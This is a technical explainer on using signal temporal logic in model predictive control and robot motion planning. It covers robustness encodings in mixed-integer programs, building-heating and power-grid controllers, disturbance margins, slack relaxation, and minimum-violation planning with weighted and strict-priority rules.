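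Encoding a yes-or-no fact as 1 or 0 can hide how badly a rule is violated. Suppose a room only has to be above 20 degrees when someone is in it, and a signal *occupied* is 1 or 0. The rule is G(occupied > 0.5 → T > 20). While the room is occupied, the implication scores max(−0.5, T − 20). A room at 15 degrees scores −0.5, the same as one at 19, because changing the occupancy signal by 0.5 would also stop the violation. A controller that maximises this score gains nothing by warming a very cold room unless it can get it above 19.5 degrees. Using 100 for occupied and −100 for empty, with the cutoff at 0, solves this because the score then follows the temperature down to 80 degrees below zero.

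## Controlling a building's climate: temporal logic in model predictive control

Robustness is computed from a temperature record, but a heating system has to decide how much to heat before those temperatures occur. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller makes this decision at each step by measuring the current state, using a model to plan inputs over a finite horizon, and applying only the first input. It then measures and plans again. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Raman, Donzé and colleagues, 2017) extends a 2014 conference paper that showed how to include an STL formula in the planning problem.

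### Planning once and planning repeatedly

In the *open-loop* problem, the controller plans the whole run at the start, using the initial state and a forecast of outside influences such as the weather. It searches for the input sequence that minimises a cost function, such as energy use, while producing a run that satisfies the formula. If the designer specifies no cost function, Raman and colleagues maximise robustness instead.

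In the *receding-horizon* problem, which is the MPC version, the controller solves a shorter problem at every step, starting from the latest measurement and using a new forecast.

An open-loop plan can also cover an infinite run if it ends in a state it has visited before, because the controller can then repeat the loop forever. Requiring such a loop may miss solutions, since a temperature can satisfy a formula without ever repeating exactly.

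### Turning a formula into linear constraints

Raman and colleagues translate the planning problem into a *mixed-integer linear program*, which minimises a linear function of its variables under linear constraints. Some of the variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. The first constraints come from the building model and link each temperature to the previous one and to the heating.

The formula supplies the rest. Each inequality gets a binary variable at each step, which is 1 if the inequality holds there and 0 if not. For "T > 20" at step t, the variable z_t appears in two constraints:

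- T_t − 20 ≤ M·z_t − ε
- 20 − T_t ≤ M·(1 − z_t) − ε

M is a number larger than any margin that can occur, say 100, and ε is a small one, say 0.01. If z_t = 1, the second constraint requires a temperature of at least 20.01, and the first only requires it to be below 120. If z_t = 0, the first requires at most 19.99, and the second has no practical effect. Because M is so large, only one of the two constraints matters in practice for each value of z_t. Engineers call this the big-M method.

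Every larger part of the formula gets a variable z of its own:

| Part of the formula | Constraints on z |
|---|---|
| not p | z = 1 − z_p |
| p₁ and … and p_m | z ≤ each z_i, and z ≥ z₁ + … + z_m − (m − 1) |
| p₁ or … or p_m | z ≥ each z_i, and z ≤ z₁ + … + z_m |

These variables don't have to be declared as whole numbers, because the constraints force them to 0 or 1 once the variables for the inequalities are 0 or 1.

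"Always" becomes an "and" over the steps in its interval, and "eventually" an "or". The earlier formula F[0,1] G[0,2](T > 20), for example, unrolls into

(z₀ and z₁ and z₂) or (z₁ and z₂ and z₃).

The translation handles "until" (p U q) one step at a time, as the automata for LTL[F] do. A final constraint sets the variable for the whole formula at step 0 to 1. The solver then chooses the heating, the temperatures and the binary variables together.

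Some formulas need no binary variables. "Always above 20" is a list of linear inequalities, one for each step. Raman and colleagues prove that the same is true of any formula built from linear inequalities and their negations with only "and" and "always". If the rest of the problem is also linear, the whole problem is an ordinary linear program, which a solver can solve in polynomial time. "Or" and "eventually" are harder because the solver has to choose which part of the formula to satisfy, or at which step to satisfy it.

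### A second encoding that carries the margin

The binary variables record whether the formula holds but not by how much. The second encoding therefore gives each part of the formula a variable r equal to its robustness. For an inequality such as T > 20, r is simply T − 20. For "and", r has to be the minimum of the values r₁, …, r_m, which requires a binary variable p_i for each of them:

- p₁ + … + p_m = 1
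- r ≤ r_i for every i
- r ≥ r_i − M·(1 − p_i) for every i

The second line keeps r from exceeding the minimum. The third makes r at least as large as the value that the p variables select, so that value must be the smallest one. With margins of −0.5, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.2, the only solution is p₁ = 1 and r = −0.5. "Or" works the same way with the maximum. The designer can require a minimum score for the whole formula or use the score as the objective.

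Raman and colleagues compared the encodings on four formulas, with a horizon of 30 steps and a sampling time of 0.025 seconds. The controller could set three signals x₁, x₂ and x₃ directly, so there was no system model to slow things down. The robust encoding had to reach a score of 0.1. Each cell gives the Boolean encoding first and the robust one second:

| Formula | Constraints | Set-up time (s) | Solving time (s) |
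|---|---|---|---|
| G[0,0.1](x₁ > 0.1) | 154 / 488 | 1.71 / 2.04 | 0.0070 / 0.0085 |
| G[0,0.1](x₁ > 0.1) ∧ G[0,0.1](x₂ < −0.5) | 364 / 897 | 1.94 / 2.69 | 0.0115 / 0.0229 |
| G[0,0.5] F[0,0.1](x₁ > 0.1) | 244 / 1282 | 1.84 / 3.15 | 0.0064 / 0.1356 |
| F[0,0.2](x₁ > 0.1 ∧ F[0,0.1](x₂ > 0.1) ∧ F[0,0.1](x₃ > 0.1)) | 574 / 1330 | 2.29 / 3.37 | 0.2167 / 238.6 |

Raman and colleagues summarise the robust encoding as having 3 to 5 times more constraints (2.3 to 5.3 in their table) for hardly twice the computing time, except on the last formula. But most of the time on the first three formulas goes into setting up the program, which an MPC controller can do once in advance. Solving alone takes about 21 times longer with the robust encoding on the third formula and about 1,100 times longer on the fourth. These are the two formulas with "eventually", although Raman and colleagues say the reason for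 the slow case is hard to pinpoint without further investigation.

### Heating a building while people are in it

Raman and colleagues' first application is heating and ventilation. The model treats a building like an electrical circuit, with rooms and walls as nodes that store heat and pass it to their neighbours. Sunlight, outside air and the people inside add or remove heat. They fitted the model to historical data and compared its output with measurements from a zone of a library at the University of California, Berkeley. The ventilation supplies air at a constant temperature, so the controller sets only the air flow. It plans 12 hours ahead, in 24 half-hour steps.

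The rule is that the temperature must exceed a comfort level whenever the room is occupied:

G[0,H](occ > 0 → T > T_comf).

Here *occ* is 1 when someone is in the room and 0 otherwise, and the controller knows the schedule in advance. It minimises the total air flow, as a stand-in for energy cost, subject to this rule. With the robust encoding, setting up the program took 4.1 seconds and solving it took 0.15 seconds, both short compared with a half-hour step. The article shows the simulated temperatures but doesn't compare energy use with that of a conventional controller.

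This is an easy test of the logic. Since the schedule is known, the formula amounts to a temperature limit at each occupied step, which linear constraints can express without binary variables.

The rule's occupancy threshold also affects the score. In an empty room *occ* is 0, so "not occ > 0" has a margin of 0, and the implication scores max(0, T − T_comf). A cold empty room therefore scores 0. This is acceptable if the program requires a score of at least 0, but a required margin of even 0.1 would make the controller heat empty rooms. Using occ > 0.5 instead gives every empty room a score of at least 0.5.

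### Keeping a power grid in balance

The second application is a small power grid with two control areas. When demand changes, the frequency and the power exchanged between areas drift from their planned values. The *area control error* combines both deviations into one number. The controller can reduce this error by using ancillary power, which is limited in amount and in how quickly it can change.

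An earlier controller for this model minimised the error itself. Raman and colleagues instead put the error in the formula and minimise the ancillary power. In each area, whenever the error reaches 0.01 in size, it must fall below 0.01 again within τ seconds:

G(|error| ≥ 0.01 → F[0,τ] |error| < 0.01).

The controller met the deadline in simulations with τ = 5 and τ = 10. An engineer can read and change τ directly in the formula, whereas a penalty on the error would influence the recovery time only indirectly.

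However, the formula doesn't require the error to stay small. An error that dips below 0.01 for a moment every few seconds satisfies it, and a controller that saves ancillary power may do no more than that. Replacing the last part with F[0,τ] G[0,s] |error| < 0.01 would require the error to stay small for s seconds.

### From one horizon to the whole run

A formula with time bounds depends on only a limited part of the run. The length of that part is the sum of the upper bounds of the nested operators, so G[0,10] F[1,6] p depends on 16 time units. A controller can plan over that whole period and, when it plans again, keep the inputs it has already applied fixed.

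Requirements such as "the room must be warm at least once in any three consecutive readings" apply indefinitely. This one is written G F[0,2](T > 20), which means that the bounded part, F[0,2](T > 20), must hold from every step. A controller can satisfy the bounded part in each new plan and still break the rule. Suppose the room is cold and the controller plans to warm it in two steps' time, the latest moment the formula allows. It applies the first input, which is no heating, and plans again. The new plan also warms the room in two steps' time. If this repeats at every step, every plan satisfies F[0,2](T > 20) but the room never gets warm.

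The controller therefore has to keep track of requirements left over from earlier readings. If the previous reading and the current one are both cold, the three-step window that began with the previous reading can only be satisfied at the next step. Sadraddini and Belta (2015), in *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control*, include these earlier requirements in the constraints. If the bounded part of the rule extends h steps ahead, their controller requires a score of at least 0 from each of the previous h steps, as well as from the current step and some later ones. They prove that if the controller can satisfy these constraints at every step, the whole infinite run satisfies the rule.

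Raman and colleagues prove a similar result for a controller that plans 2h steps ahead and stores the earlier inputs. Their proof also assumes an exact forecast of all outside influences over those 2h steps, but weather forecasts are never exact.

### When the next problem has no solution

Both proofs assume that the controller finds a solution at every step, but nothing so far guarantees this. Suppose a heater can warm a room by at most one degree per step. The room has cooled to 15 degrees overnight, people arrive at step 20 and expect 20 degrees, and the controller plans four steps ahead. At step 15 the arrival is still beyond its horizon, so it leaves the heater off to save energy. At step 16 the arrival comes within the horizon, but four steps of heating can only bring the room to 19 degrees. The controller could solve its problem at every earlier step, but choosing the solutions that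 used the least energy made the problem at step 16 unsolvable.

A horizon of five steps would have been enough here, and Raman and colleagues also rely on a sufficiently long horizon. A more general solution is to restrict the state in which each plan may end. In the example, each plan could be required to end at a temperature high enough for full-power heating to reach 20 degrees before the next arrival.

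If every plan must end in a set of states where the controller can keep the system forever despite disturbances, each solvable problem leads to another solvable one, a property called *recursive feasibility*. *Formal Synthesis of Control Strategies for Positive Monotone Systems* (2017) notes that STL constraints alone don't guarantee feasibility, and uses such a set for rules that must hold forever. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Time Interval Decomposition* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to long formulas with a finite time horizon. It splits the formula into time intervals to reduce the computation, and uses end conditions to ensure that meeting the requirements of one interval leaves those of the next achievable.

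The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. In *Context-Triggered Robust MPC for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), the end condition guarantees feasibility only for the nominal system, the model without disturbances.

### A margin against errors in the model

A controller that minimises energy under a hard limit will usually run right at the limit. Suppose a room must stay at or above 20 degrees, and at each step it loses a tenth of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. If the forecast is 10 degrees outside, the controller plans one degree of heating per step to hold the room at 20. If it is actually 9 degrees outside, the room ends the first step at 19.9. Measuring and planning again doesn't help if the forecast is still one degree too high, because the room then stays at 19.9.

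Requiring a score of 0.1 instead of 0 solves this. The controller now aims for 20.1, and the room settles at exactly 20. If the forecast had been right, this would have used 1% more heating.

Sadraddini and Belta use a known bound on the disturbances to calculate how much margin is necessary. They first remove every "not" from the formula by reversing inequalities, so that raising a margin can never lower the score. For each inequality and each future step, they calculate the lowest margin that any possible disturbance could cause, and they require the formula to hold with all these lowest margins at once. The controller has to check only this one case, so the program is no larger than it would be without disturbances.

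The method is cautious because it combines worst cases that may not occur together. Suppose at least one of two rooms must be at 20 degrees or more, both are at 20.6, and a draught can lower their temperatures by one degree in total. Both rooms would fall below 20 only if they lost more than 1.2 degrees in total, so the plan is safe. The method rejects it because it assumes that each room loses the whole degree and falls to 19.6.

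Sadraddini and Belta tested the controller on a simulated object that had to swing back and forth. Its position had to be between 2 and 4, and also between −4 and −2, at least once in any five consecutive steps. The controller minimised the force it used, and each plan took less than 0.1 seconds to compute. They ran five scenarios:

| Largest disturbance | Largest force | Controller | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
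| 0 | 20 | ignores disturbances | just touches the edges of the two ranges; score always 0 |
| 0.2 | 20 | ignores disturbances | sometimes violates the rule |
| 0.2 | 20 | plans for the worst case | goes further into both ranges; score always above 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | plans for the worst case | finds no plan that is certain to work |
| 0.2 | 2 | plans for the worst case | can't satisfy the rule; swings as far as it can |

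The first two rows show the same problem as the room at 19.9 degrees. In the fourth scenario, a shorter horizon gave better results because worst-case disturbances add up over a long plan. A longer horizon lets a controller plan for later demands, but makes its predictions more pessimistic.

If nobody knows a bound on the disturbances, the controller can use samples of them. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair*, plan a car's movements so that the rules hold in ten sampled futures of the traffic around it, then test the plan on 59 new samples. A plan that breaks a rule more than 5% of the time has a less than 5% chance of passing all 59 tests. Of 251 plans that passed, 250 had an estimated violation rate below 5% when each was checked on 10,000 further samples. The guarantee from the 59 tests assumes that real traffic behaves like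 the samples.

### The least violation when nothing satisfies the formula

With a hard constraint, the solver in the heating example reports at step 16 that the problem has no solution, and the heater gets no instruction at all. Raman and colleagues mention that the robust encoding makes it easy to relax the constraint, by allowing a score slightly below 0. Sadraddini and Belta let the program work out how far below 0 it has to go. They add the same amount ζ ("slack") to every margin and minimise

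cost + M·ζ,

where ζ can't be negative and M is very large, 100,000 in their tests. If some plan satisfies the formula, the penalty keeps ζ at 0 and the controller minimises the cost as usual. If not, reducing ζ takes priority over the cost. The smallest possible ζ equals the size of the violation under the best plan. In the heating example that is one degree, so the controller heats at full power and reaches 19.

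This guidance is the main thing that the number adds when a rule is out of reach.

Because every margin gets the same slack, one unavoidable violation also relaxes all the other requirements. Suppose rooms A and B should both be at 20 degrees, but A's heater can only manage 19. The slack has to be 1, which lowers the requirement for B to 19 as well. The controller then saves energy by letting B cool to 19, although it could have kept B at 20. A past violation can have the same effect, since the slack also applies to stored readings. Under a rule that covers several steps, one cold reading keeps the slack above zero until that reading leaves the controller's memory. If the controller uses the slack to save energy in the meantime, it creates new cold readings that keep the slack above zero for longer.

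Sadraddini and Belta suggest separate or weighted slacks for different margins and note that these may need tuning. The controller would keep room B at 20 if each room had its own slack and the penalty were on their sum.

Wu and Lyu give an example where the choice of what to relax matters more. A simulated car approaches a junction with an ambulance close behind it when a pedestrian steps into the road. The rules require the car to stay in its lane and keep its distance from both, but it can't do all of this at once. Emergency braking causes a collision with the ambulance. A controller that minimizes the total violation of the rules brakes gently and almost hits the pedestrian. Wu and Lyu's controller limits how far each rule may be relaxed, then compares plans by the collision risk to each other road user. It leaves the lane and passes the pedestrian safely. Another way to make this choice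 is to rank the rules by priority, as route planners often do.

### Averages and discounts in the same program

The robust encoding for STL would also work for the satisfaction values of LTL[F]. A weighted average is even simpler to encode than a minimum, because r = λ·r₁ + (1 − λ)·r₂ is already a linear constraint and needs no binary variable. The encoding can also handle discounting, because over a fixed horizon the value of Fη p is the largest of the numbers η(i)·r_i, and the weights η(i) are constants. With η(i) = 0.9^i and the building's horizon of 24 steps, ignoring later steps changes the value by at most 0.9^25, or about 0.07.

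Combining averages with discounts makes exact threshold questions undecidable in general, but the proof relies on runs with arbitrarily large counts. Within a fixed horizon, the combination becomes an ordinary mixed-integer program, which a designer could use to weigh, say, quick heating against low noise. The building and micro-grid controllers use only STL.

### How long the computation takes

The time to solve a mixed-integer program can grow exponentially with the number of binary variables. The standard version of the Boolean encoding uses one binary variable for each inequality at each step. Kurtz and Lin (2022), in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables*, reduce the number by using binary variables only where the formula offers a choice.

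"And" and "always" involve no choice between options, so they need only linear constraints. For an "or" with N options, Kurtz and Lin number the options and use binary variables as the binary digits of the chosen option's number. This takes log₂(N + 1) variables, rounded up, where the extra 1 stands for "none of them". For the formula "always a and eventually b" over 63 steps, the standard encoding uses 126 binary variables and Kurtz and Lin's uses 6.

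They compared the encodings on four tasks for a simulated robot. Each cell gives the standard encoding first and the new one second:

| Task | Steps | Binary variables | Solving time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit one of two targets, then a goal | 25 | 1216 / 89 | 0.662 / 0.579 |
| | 50 | 2616 / 166 | 749 / 13.3 |
| Reach a goal through narrow passages | 25 | 624 / 318 | 2.27 / 5.92 |
| | 50 | 1124 / 619 | 168.8 / 158.1 |
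| Visit one target from each of five groups | 25 | 1144 / 441 | 3.36 / 16.8 |
| | 50 | 2244 / 846 | over 7500 / 2666 |
| Collect keys to open doors | 25 | 3432 / 2355 | 8.46 / 8.75 |
| | 50 | 11832 / 8433 | over 7500 / 1392 |

The new encoding is faster on all four tasks with 50 steps but slower on three of the four with 25. Kurtz and Lin suspect that the commercial solver Gurobi uses the standard encoding's extra variables to simplify the problem before solving it. When they switched off this simplification for the narrow-passages task with 25 steps, the standard encoding took over an hour and the new one about a minute.

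The number of binary variables also depends on how the designer writes the formula. "a or b or c" needs two, while "a or (b or c)" needs four. Merging nested choices reduces the number, but Kurtz and Lin found that it doesn't always reduce the solving time.

An MPC controller has to solve such a problem at every step. A building with half-hour steps has 1,800 seconds for each, so most of these times would be acceptable. A moving robot would have to plan in advance or use a much shorter horizon. Wu and Lyu's car has control steps of 0.1 seconds. Finding a plan that satisfies all the rules takes 0.10 to 0.15 seconds, but finding the best relaxation takes between about 1 and 45 seconds, depending on the scenario and how fine the search is, so Wu and Lyu computed the manoeuvres before running the simulation.

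A controller can also avoid mixed-integer programs altogether by using Bahari Kordabad and colleagues' ranked search through sets of inequalities. Suppose a room must be warm at least once during steps 0 to 2 and at least once during steps 1 to 3. The room meets both requirements if it is warm at step 1, at step 2, or at both step 0 and step 3, so there are three sets of inequalities to try.

In their tests with vehicles and charging stations, the solver with integer variables was the open-source program SCIP. It had up to 10,000 seconds for each run and stopped at its first solution:

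| Vehicles | Ranked search (s) | Successful SCIP runs | Average time of these runs (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 10 of 10 | 132 |
| 4 | 13.1 | 10 of 10 | 563 |
| 5 | 64.6 | 9 of 10 | 1301 |
| 6 | 42.2 | 3 of 10 | 2098 |
| 7 | 75.8 | 2 of 10 | 6492 |
| 8 | 134.5 | 1 of 10 | 5046 |

Every solution that SCIP found also had a higher cost than the one from the ranked search. But the ranked search stops at the first set that works, so another set might allow a plan with a lower cost. It also plans the whole 20-step run once, and even the fastest of these times is too long for replanning while a vehicle is moving. The number of sets can grow very quickly with the number of choices in the formula.

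Smith and Leahy (2026), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use a solver that handles "and" and "or" directly instead of translating them into arithmetic. For teams of robots moving between fixed locations, their solver was 50% to 96% faster than SCIP with a standard encoding, with the largest gains for small teams and long horizons. Gurobi was still faster than both, which they attribute to years of engineering. They haven't yet extended the method to systems with continuous dynamics, such as the temperature of a room.

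## Planning a route when the rules cannot all be kept

Suppose a robot must not go on any carpet until it reaches the slippers, but a carpet lies across the only way to them. No route satisfies this rule, written ¬carpet U slippers, so a Boolean planner returns no route. An owner who cares more about slippers than carpets would still want the robot to cross the carpet. Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues (2015), in *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost*, use this example to introduce a planner that finds the least bad route.

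### A price for each proposition

The designer gives each atomic proposition a price, here 1 for *carpet* and 10 for *slippers*. The planner compares the robot's run with a run that satisfies the formula, and adds up the prices of the propositions on which they differ:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's run | floor | carpet | floor | slippers |
| Satisfying run | floor | floor | floor | slippers |
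| Cost | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Crossing the carpet has a cost of 1. If the robot stays where it is, its run is "floor". The closest satisfying run of that length is "slippers", so staying has a cost of 10. The *distance to satisfaction* of a run is its lowest total cost against any satisfying run of the same length. It is 0 if the run satisfies the formula, so lower is better here.

When several propositions differ at the same step, the designer can either add their penalties or count only the highest. Entering a spot that is both wet (penalty 3) and private (penalty 2) then incurs a penalty of 5 or 3. Lahijanian and colleagues recommend the sum for independent tasks and the maximum for dependent ones.

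A new step begins only when a proposition becomes true or false, so crossing a carpet carries a penalty of 1 whether the robot takes two seconds or stays there for an hour, while stepping off and back on carries a penalty of 2. The penalty for a proposition is also the same whether the robot enters a place it should avoid or misses a place it should visit. Designers who want to separate these cases can define their own penalty for each mismatch.

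### Searching for the cheapest route

The planner accepts *co-safe* formulas, which a finite run can satisfy whatever happens later. "Reach the slippers" is co-safe, but "never go on a carpet" is not. A finite automaton recognises the satisfying runs. The automaton for "reach the slippers" needs only three states: "waiting", "done" and "failed".

Lahijanian and colleagues add the option of treating a step as if other propositions held there, with a penalty equal to the difference. When the robot is on the carpet, the automaton can either move to "failed" with no penalty or stay in "waiting" by treating the carpet as bare floor, with a penalty of 1. The planner combines the automaton with a map, so that each node is a location plus an automaton state, and looks for the path to "done" with the lowest total penalty. If several paths tie, it chooses the one that is easiest to drive.

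The extra options add no states to the automaton. The search takes polynomial time in the size of the combined graph, but the automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. LTL[F] could in theory solve the same problem, but Lahijanian and colleagues considered it impractical because it required building so many automata.

In tests, the planner routed a simulated car-like robot through an office with five regions, numbered 0 to 4. Region 1 has a weight of 3, region 3 a weight of 2, and the others a weight of 1. The doors to regions 0 and 1 are closed. In the third task, obstacles also block the corridors, so the robot must pass through region 3 or 4 to reach region 2.

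| Task | Cheapest route | Cost | Average planning time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit regions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order | visits 2, 3 and 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4.13 |
| Visit 1 and then 3, or 0 and then 4 | visits 4 | 1 | 2.36 |
| Avoid 3 and 4 until reaching 2; then visit 1 and then 3, or visit 0 | passes through 4 and stops at 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2.66 |

In the second task, the robot skips region 0 because the penalty is lower than for skipping region 1. But suppose the robot should collect a parcel in region 0 and deliver it to region 4. Going to region 4 without the parcel incurs a penalty of 1 and skipping both regions incurs a penalty of 2, so the planner sends the robot to region 4 with nothing to deliver. Penalties on single propositions can't express that one visit is only worthwhile after another.

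### Rules that have no price

A designer may not want to put any price on hitting an obstacle. Cai, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Receding Horizon Control Based Online Motion Planning with Partially Infeasible LTL Specifications*, therefore divide the formula into hard and soft rules. Breaking a hard rule has infinite cost. For soft rules, the violation at each step is the number of propositions that would have to be different for the step to be allowed. The cost of a route is

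distance + β · violation,

where the designer chooses β. Unlike the office tasks, these rules can apply forever. In one example, a robot has to visit two stations again and again, but obstacles make this impossible. The route with the least violation keeps visiting one of them.

The infinite cost gives hard rules absolute priority as long as some route keeps them. If every route breaks one, all routes have the same infinite cost, so the planner cannot favour a minor breach over a serious one. Soft rules are traded against distance only through the exchange rate β. With β = 10, the robot breaks a soft rule once to avoid a 15-metre detour.

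The robot also collects rewards that change over time. It can detect only nearby rewards, so it plans a few moves ahead and replans after each one, as in MPC. If it pursued only these rewards, it might never return to its stations, like the heater whose plan always delays warming the room. To prevent this, Cai and colleagues constrain the plan using each node's energy, which is the minimum total weight of a route from that node to the robot's long-term goals. They prove that whenever the energy is finite and the robot has not yet reached those goals, some move lowers the energy.

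Because the graph already contains the moves that break rules, the robot only has to update the costs, not the connections, when it discovers an obstacle.

### Weighted sums and strict priority

Suppose a car has two possible plans. Plan X breaks the collision rule by 0.1 and keeps the lane rule. Plan Y keeps the collision rule and breaks the lane rule by 2. With a weight of 10 for collisions and 1 for lanes, the costs are:

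| Plan | Collision violation | Lane violation | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1 | 0 | 10 · 0.1 + 1 · 0 = 1 |
| Y | 0 | 2 | 10 · 0 + 1 · 2 = 2 |

Plan X has the lower weighted sum. Under *strict priority*, also called lexicographic order, the lane rule matters only if the plans tie on the collision rule, so the planner chooses Y.

A collision weight above 20 would also select Y. But if another plan breaks the collision rule by only 0.01 and keeps the lane rule, the weight must be above 200 to select Y. In general, if any two plans with different collision violations differ by at least δ on that rule, and no two plans differ by more than R on the lane rule, then any collision weight above R/δ reproduces strict priority. If collision violations can be arbitrarily small, there may be no such δ. For any weight w, a plan that keeps the lane rule and has a collision violation below 2/w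 is then preferred to Y.

For rules that are either kept or broken, δ and R are both 1, so with two rules any weight above 1 is enough. With more rules, the weights can be 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because each is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones. Large enough weights also work in linear programs, because the best value always occurs at one of finitely many corners, so the differences between corners can't become arbitrarily small.

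If violations vary continuously, no other formula for combining them into one number can reproduce strict priority either. Under such a formula, the scores for lane violations between 0 and 1 would span an interval for each amount of collision violation. These intervals could not overlap, because the collision rule always comes first, so there would be as many separate intervals as real numbers. This is impossible because each interval would contain a fraction that no other interval contains, and the fractions are countable while the real numbers are not.

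Strict priority can also give absurd results when plans differ only slightly on the higher-priority rule. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) point out that a plan violating the first rule by 3.005 and the second by 100 ranks ahead of one violating them by 3.006 and 2.

Both methods can miss a sensible compromise. Suppose plan A breaks only the speed rule, by 4, plan B breaks only the lane rule, by 4, and plan C breaks each by 2.5. No choice of weights gives C the lowest weighted total, because the lower of A's and B's totals is always at most twice the sum of the weights, while C's is 2.5 times that sum. Strict priority also chooses A or B. Maximising the ordinary robustness of "speed rule and lane rule" would choose C, because its largest violation is 2.5, compared with 4 for A and B.

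A strict order can also rank criteria for a single task, rather than separate rules. *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, 2015) plans for robots whose actions have random outcomes, and puts the probability of finishing the task first, then progress towards it, then cost.

### Twelve traffic rules in one number

Halder and colleagues make strict priority workable by rounding each violation to one of a few levels. Suppose a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. Avoiding a collision comes first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. The collision rule has violation levels 0 and 1, progress has levels 0 to 6, and the lane rule has levels 0 to 3. In binary, these levels take up one, three and two digits. Writing the digits next to each other gives the score

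32 · collision + 4 · progress + lane.

| Plan | Collision | Progress | Lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtakes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Overtakes but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in its lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

This is again a weighted sum, but the weights now reproduce strict priority because there are only finitely many levels. Without rounding, the third plan would come first because it gets slightly further than the first two. Rounding prevents most tiny differences from deciding the outcome, although two nearly identical violations can still round to different levels.

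Halder and colleagues ranked twelve rules for their driving tests. The car's physical limits come first, followed by avoiding collisions and making way for ambulances. Distances to others, lanes, right of way and speed limits are further down, and keeping to the schedule comes last. The first two rules have two levels each and the other ten have 32, so the score needs 2 + 10 · 5 = 52 binary digits. The first rule has a weight of 2^51, or about two quadrillion.

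With only two levels for collisions, a light touch counts the same as a severe crash. If every plan involves a collision, they all tie on this rule, and the ambulance rule decides between them. The method allows more levels, which could separate light collisions from severe ones.

The score jumps whenever a violation reaches another level, so methods that follow gradients can't minimise it. Halder and colleagues try up to 1,000 random variations of the planned inputs and average them, giving the best ones the most weight. They repeat this 20 times, making the variations smaller each time. The method isn't guaranteed to find the best plan from a limited number of samples, but on 10,000 small problems with known solutions, its scores were on average 0.26% above the optimum, compared with 4.13% for an earlier version.

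They then tested it on 1,750 scenarios from the traffic benchmark CommonRoad. The usual way to apply strict priority is to solve one optimization problem for each rule, holding the violations of all higher rules at their best values. With the same sampling solver, this method took 4.9 seconds on average and found no plan in 51.3% of the scenarios. Optimizing the single score took 0.38 seconds. Where both methods succeeded, their plans were almost equally good.

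The failures come from sampling, not from strict priority itself. The best plan for one rule always meets the conditions of the next problem, but new random samples may all fail to meet them. The 0.38 seconds is also longer than the planner's 0.2-second time step, so this implementation is too slow to replan at every step on a real road.

In a simulated left turn, the car moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane and braked hard when another driver cut in. Getting it to return required a different measure of violation, because ordinary robustness doesn't improve when a car that has already moved aside returns sooner. With a form of time robustness, which Halder and colleagues also tried, the car left the road and didn't come back.

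Their own measure is the size of a violation plus its remaining duration times a weight. With the weight they chose, another time step outside the lane counts as much as another metre of deviation. They use the same weight for every rule, including rules whose violations aren't measured in metres, so the choice of units matters here too.

### Moving the deadline

A robot can't pick up an object from 30 centimetres away, but it may be able to pick it up a few seconds late. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2022) therefore keeps the limits on position fixed and relaxes the times.

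Each task receives a penalty between 0 and 1. For "eventually", the penalty is the number of steps by which the robot is early or late, divided by the largest number the designer allows. For "always", it is the number of steps missing at the start and end of the interval, divided by the allowed number. A task that exceeds its allowance receives a penalty of 1, and the planner drops it. The penalty for "and" is the average of its parts' penalties, and the penalty for "or" is the lowest of them. The planner minimises the total penalty with a mixed-integer program.

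In one example, a signal must stay above a limit from step 15 to step 60, which is 46 steps, and fall below another limit at some point from step 75 to step 120. The allowance for each task is 46 steps:

| | Steps missing from the first task | Delay in the second task | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 | 9 | 0 | (9/46 + 0)/2 ≈ 0.10 |
| Signal 2 | 18 | 4 | (18/46 + 4/46)/2 ≈ 0.24 |

Both signals have the same right time robustness because they share the violation that determines the minimum. The new cost also distinguishes a task completed at the last permitted step, which has a cost of 0, from one completed a step too late, although both can have a time robustness of 0.

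The penalty for breaking an "always" rule depends on when the gap occurs. Suppose a robot must stay in a region for 21 steps, and the designer allows the largest possible relaxation. Arriving nine steps late gives a penalty of 9/21, or about 0.43. Leaving for only the middle step gives a penalty of 1, because the relaxed interval can shrink from both ends but must include the middle. This suits a task such as holding a part while glue dries, but not guarding a door, where a short absence matters less than a long one.

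The planner can also drop one task to reduce delays to the others. Buyukkocak and Aksaray use a robot that must visit region A between steps 32 and 42, stay in region C from step 47 to step 67, and visit region B between steps 77 and 87. Suppose it can only reach A three steps late, which also makes it three steps late for C. If each task's delay is divided by an allowance equal to the length of its interval, the average penalty is (3/11 + 3/21 + 0)/3, or about 0.14. Dropping A and doing the rest on time would give an average of 1/3, so the robot visits A. But if the visit delayed eight later tasks by two steps each, and each had an 11-step window, those delays would add 16/11 to the total penalty. Dropping A would add only 1, so the planner would drop it.

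### When an assumption turns out to be false

A route may also fail because the map is wrong. In a second set of tests, the office robot planned as if all the doors were open until its sensor detected a closed one. It then braked, updated its map and planned again. It planned four times per task on average, with total planning times between 7.7 and 23.2 seconds. In Lahijanian and colleagues' example runs, the final costs were 4, 1 and 2, the same as when the robot's map showed the closed doors from the start.

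That won't always happen, because replanning can't undo a violation. If there were a closed door behind the carpet, the robot would incur a penalty of 1 for crossing the carpet and then another 10 for missing the slippers. A robot that knew about the door would stay where it was and incur only the penalty of 10.

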